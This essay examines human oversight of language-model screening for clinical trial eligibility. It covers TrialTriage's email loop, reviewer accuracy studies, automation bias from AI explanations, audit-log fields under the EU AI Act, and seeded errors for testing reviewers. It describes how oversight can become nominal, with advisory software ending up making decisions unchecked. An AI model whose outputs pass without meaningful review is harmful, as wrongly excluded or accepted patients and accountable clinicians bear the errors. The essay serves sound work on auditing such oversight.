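A correct answer can also come from a faulty rule that has not yet caused an error. A model that treats every apixaban dose as too high will be right about each patient who takes 5 mg twice daily, and a hospital that checks 200 such entries will find no mistakes. Past accuracy predicts future accuracy only while the patients stay similar. If the hospital knows whether the model's answer depended on the dose, it can predict what the model will do when a patient takes less.

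Contested readings are the hardest case because the parties are arguing about the reason itself. If the model stores Martin's smile as a statement because "he answered a direct question on purpose", his lawyer can argue that he was only nervous. A judge must respond to that argument, but it may not change the stored classification, since the model could have reached it for another reason and would give the same answer again. Lawyers can cross-examine a human expert and hold the expert to the same reasoning in the next case, but nothing commits a model to the same reasoning in its next reply. In such cases, a person should decide the point and sign the reason, and the record should mark the model's own explanation as untested.

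## Having people review the record

A hospital that wants people to settle doubtful entries has to choose which entries they see, because the software would save no work if somebody reread every chart. For the patient on apixaban, a sensible queue would include the date of the last tablet, which the model interpreted; the dose, which it left unresolved; and the kidney result, which meets its criterion only under the hospital's six-month policy. The age can be left out. A person should also review every exclusion and a random audit sample of everything else.

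### Asking the investigator

Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, describes software that asks a person only for the facts it lacks. It is meant for phase I cancer trials, the first tests of a new drug in patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts seven facts from a short description of the patient, and a rule engine classifies the case as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. The steps after that are:

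1. For an ambiguous case, the software emails the investigator and asks for the missing or unclear fact.
2. If nobody replies within 24 hours, it sends a second email. After another 24 hours it hands the case over for manual review.
3. When a reply arrives, the model judges whether it contains usable information. "I will investigate it" does not.
4. The model extracts the new facts from a usable reply, and the rule engine classifies the case again.
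5. A final email asks the investigator to approve all the classifications.

Kern tested the email loop on six invented cases, answering the emails in the investigator's place. Four replies supplied the missing facts, and the software reclassified those patients as eligible. The other two replies contained nothing usable, so those cases stayed ambiguous. The test confirms that the steps work in sequence, but a busy investigator may reply late, vaguely or not at all.

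TrialTriage also classified all 90 of Kern's invented cases correctly in the final run, though language models had written them from the same seven criteria as the rule. At first, its answers disagreed with the answer key on more than half of the cases written by Grok, because the rule engine recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern then corrected the engine.

The software sends an email only when it detects a missing value. An invented dose would hide the gap, so people need to review exclusions even when every field has a value.

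An investigator's reply is also a new source text that a model can misread. Suppose the investigator writes, "Last tablet 23 November, low dose I think." The model might store the dose as preventive and drop the "I think". The investigator could later approve the classification "eligible" without seeing the stored dose. It would be safer to send the extracted value back for confirmation before running the rule again, and to store the email with the value. The version of the workflow platform that Kern used kept its log for only seven days, so a hospital would have to export the log.

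### Entering a correction

For a disputed entry, the screen could first show the question and the chart passage with the lines around it. The reviewer would answer before seeing the model's value and reason. This takes longer, so a hospital might reserve it for entries that could reverse the decision. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when cases simply passed from one to the other.

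Reviewers should be able to open the passage behind a classification with one click. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people checked an AI's answer only when checking was easy enough.

A reviewer who disagrees with a decision should change the stored value and leave the decision to the reasoner. The new entry should cite the evidence for the change, such as a line in the chart or a phone call. The software then reruns the rule and displays the old and new decisions together. If every value is right and the decision still looks wrong, the reviewer should report the rule, because overriding the decision for one patient would leave the fault in place for the next.

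### Speed and accuracy

Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, tested a screening tool at 30 American research sites. For each criterion, the tool displayed the model's answer with a rationale and quotations, and a reviewer could confirm or correct it. The model's answers matched the reviewers' on 87% of 7,021 criteria. Reviewing a patient took about nine minutes on average, and half of the reviews took 5.5 minutes or less. The researchers compare this with 50 minutes for a manual review, a figure from a 2012 study rather than from a control group at the same sites.

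The 87% is hard to interpret because the reviewers had seen the model's answer before they judged it. When reviewers had marked only whether the patient was suitable overall, the researchers inferred the labels for individual criteria. Reviewers almost never overturned an answer that favoured the patient, and over 80% of the disagreements concerned answers that counted against the patient. Callies and colleagues suggest that coordinators are reluctant to exclude anyone without investigating further. The reviewers may also have checked favourable answers less carefully.

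The reviewers can't have read everything. The average patient had about 45 pages of records, so nine minutes would allow 12 seconds per page. They presumably read mainly the quoted passages, where a fact the software missed would not appear.

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2025, researchers assigned 4,476 patients to screening by a language model or by staff, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Over the same period, the model's group produced 458 eligible patients and 35 enrolments, compared with 284 and 19 in the manual group. About 7% of the eligible patients enrolled in each group, so there is no sign that the model accepted many unsuitable patients, although enrolment also depends on who is willing. Staff briefly reviewed the charts that the model had accepted, but they would not have noticed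 a wrongly rejected patient. The trial did not measure how many errors they caught.

Another randomised trial measured accuracy directly, using the records of cancer patients. Parikh, who co-led the study, says in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff with AI help were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for staff without it. Both groups took about 37 minutes per chart. Parikh thinks staff with AI help spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work.

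The benefit was uneven. Accuracy on tumour biomarkers rose from 81% to 91% but fell for performance status, a score of how well a patient manages daily life. Staff who used the AI did worse than staff who didn't where it was badly wrong, and did worse than the AI alone where they sometimes rejected its correct answers. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the AI alone was less accurate overall than the staff. The company Mendel.ai funded the study but, according to the institute, had no role in its design or analysis.

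*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also cites a randomised comparison with the opposite result, in which AI help saved a lot of time but did not change accuracy. A hospital that is promised both higher accuracy and large time savings should ask how thoroughly the reviewers checked the output.

People also make mistakes that a rule engine does not. Kern had five experienced reviewers classify the same 30 invented cases by hand. They made five errors in 150 classifications, and in four of them the reviewer accepted an ineligible patient. Two reviewers accepted an 83-year-old although the age limit was 80. Reviewers are more useful for checking whether the model read the chart correctly than for applying the rules.

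### The explanation a clinician prefers

A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other trial matchers, without knowing which system had produced each one, and chose the more useful explanation or declared a tie. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports 13 wins and 3 ties for VERDICT in 16 comparisons with ZSPM. In a separate sample of 16 comparisons with LLMMATCH, VERDICT had 11 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses.

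The test clearly shows that preferring an explanation is different from detecting an error. The researchers chose each sample so that VERDICT's decision contradicted the reference label in 8 of the 16 cases. Even if all three ties with ZSPM fell among those eight, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in at least five cases where its decision contradicted the label. ZSPM's decision matched the label in at least one of those five. VERDICT's explanations in that sample still averaged 4.94 out of 5 for helping the clinician understand, verify and act on the decision.

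The clinician may have had good reason to side with VERDICT, because these were the doubtful labels that AI judges had written. It is also reasonable to prefer an explanation that lists its assumptions. But finding mistakes was not part of the clinician's task, and one clinician is a small sample.

Other evidence suggests that how much people like an explanation is a poor guide to its effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the AI's predictions were wrong, people did best with the forms of help they least preferred and least trusted. Callies and colleagues mention an earlier study in which clinicians found a matcher's rationales coherent for 97% of its correct decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones.

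### Whether explanations help people find errors

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found the clearest benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

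Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to judge the advice, but their figures only partly support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 25 to 31% with the brief answer, and 63 to 80% with the ranked list. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant advantage in another analysis limited to cases where every format was equally right or wrong.

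In the same experiment, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when its step-by-step explanation contained an error, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. Following a correct diagnosis is sensible, but relying on reviewers to correct an audit trail is risky because a reviewer who agrees with the verdict may also approve an incorrect assertion recorded with it.

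*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the verdict. They had the most trouble noticing missing steps. In a trial eligibility check, such a gap could be an anticoagulant on page 40 of the patient's file that the model never extracted.

Other experiments found that explanations can do harm. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who could not check the answers accepted more of them, right or wrong, when shown reasoning traces or explanations written afterwards. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study of skin disease in which explanations made non-experts more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, which helps only while the AI is usually right. AuntMinnieEurope's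 *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that when clinicians used a deliberately biased model, adding explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Access to the evidence may partly explain why these results disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants could easily open the evidence documents. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that study, and participants often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

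Reviewers can still miss errors when they have the source in view. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly left the image unmarked, even though they had the whole mammogram in front of them. Eye tracking showed that they looked less often and for less time. A coordinator who reads "no anticoagulant found" may likewise search the chart less thoroughly.

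The VERDICT paper warns that solver traces may look authoritative even when they rest on subtle extraction errors. The worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers miss more errors in a logical derivation than in prose. The closest evidence is about charts, from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which people chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, people with AI experience switched to it 59.0% of the time if a bar chart supported it and 36.9% of the time if text did. People without AI experience switched most often when the support was text, at 73.3%. A more technical format may therefore mislead people who feel able to read it, but a bar chart is very different from a derivation. A hospital could test this by planting the same errors in derivations and in prose.

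### What an approval entry proves

Suppose the apixaban patient's record ends with "17:10, investigator: approved". If the login system is secure, this proves that someone using the investigator's account clicked a button at that time, but not that the person opened the chart or read the line about apixaban.

*Traccia* (2026) presents a platform that logs the reviewer's identity, decision and comments, and describes this logging as putting the AI Act's human oversight requirement into practice. But *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that logging and oversight are separate duties under the Act. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty without showing that a person was able to intervene. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a real system whose log identified the customer's organisation but not the individual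 user.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs leave out what passes between people and the system. They record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that existed in name only. The paper calls this omission the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum set of fields to fill it. The entries below are invented.

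| Field | Possible entry for the apixaban patient |
|---|---|
| Transfer of authority | 14:06, the case passes from the software to the coordinator |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: makes suggestions. Observed: staff accepted its last 200 exclusions unchanged |
| Oversight checkpoint | No exclusion takes effect until someone has opened the clinic note |
| Grounding | The coordinator compares "stopped last week" with line 6 of the note |
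| Repair | 16:30, the coordinator phones the patient and corrects the date |
| Owner of the final decision | The investigator, at 17:10 |

The most useful field compares the software's declared and observed roles, because software that a hospital describes as advisory can end up making the decisions. Naming an owner also matters. One of the paper's examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot.

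The paper's claim that logs without such fields fall short of Article 12 is only a legal interpretation. The practical argument is stronger. If the log shows that the coordinator opened line 6, phoned the patient and then changed the date, it is harder to believe that nobody checked anything. But each of these entries is still just a click or a typed statement. More detailed logging also means closer monitoring of staff, and *Engaged AI Governance* notes that identifying individual users could conflict with data privacy.

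### Testing the reviewers

A hospital can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting some and counting how many they catch. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a similar approach, using a test set of 60 mammograms, of which 14 had false-negative AI findings and 14 had false positives.

A trial office should put the planted entries in invented patients' files or in copies of real files, so that a planted dose can't exclude a real person from the trial. After the review, the log should mark each planted entry as a test, or an auditor might mistake it for tampering.

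If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 68 to 99%. The estimate applies to real errors only if they are as easy to find as the seeded ones. A wrong age is easy to spot when the quotation beside it gives the right one, so some seeds should be harder to find, made by deleting from the file a fact that is still in the chart. Frequent seeds can also make reviewers more alert than they would be in ordinary work, when almost every entry is right.

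Software can log how long a reviewer keeps the source page open. A very short time can show that the reviewer didn't check the source, since nobody can check a 45-page chart in four seconds. A long time is weak evidence of checking, because a coordinator might open the note and then answer the phone. Clutter can also add time. AuntMinnie reports that mammograms with four or more AI prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. If managers reward longer times, staff will leave pages open without reading them.

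**Override rates.** The share of entries that reviewers change is easy to calculate and easy to misread. Suppose the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 entries, and two reviewers each change 50 entries:

| | Wrong entries corrected | Right entries spoiled | Errors left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewer B | 10 | 40 | 80 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, but Reviewer B leaves the record worse than the model did. Separate rates for changes in the patient's favour and changes against the patient would be more useful, because they could reveal a pattern like the one at the 30 American sites.

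A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Seeded errors can help distinguish the two. If reviewers change fewer real entries but still catch 18 of 20 seeded errors, the model has probably improved, whereas a fall to 9 of 20 suggests they are approving entries without reading the chart.
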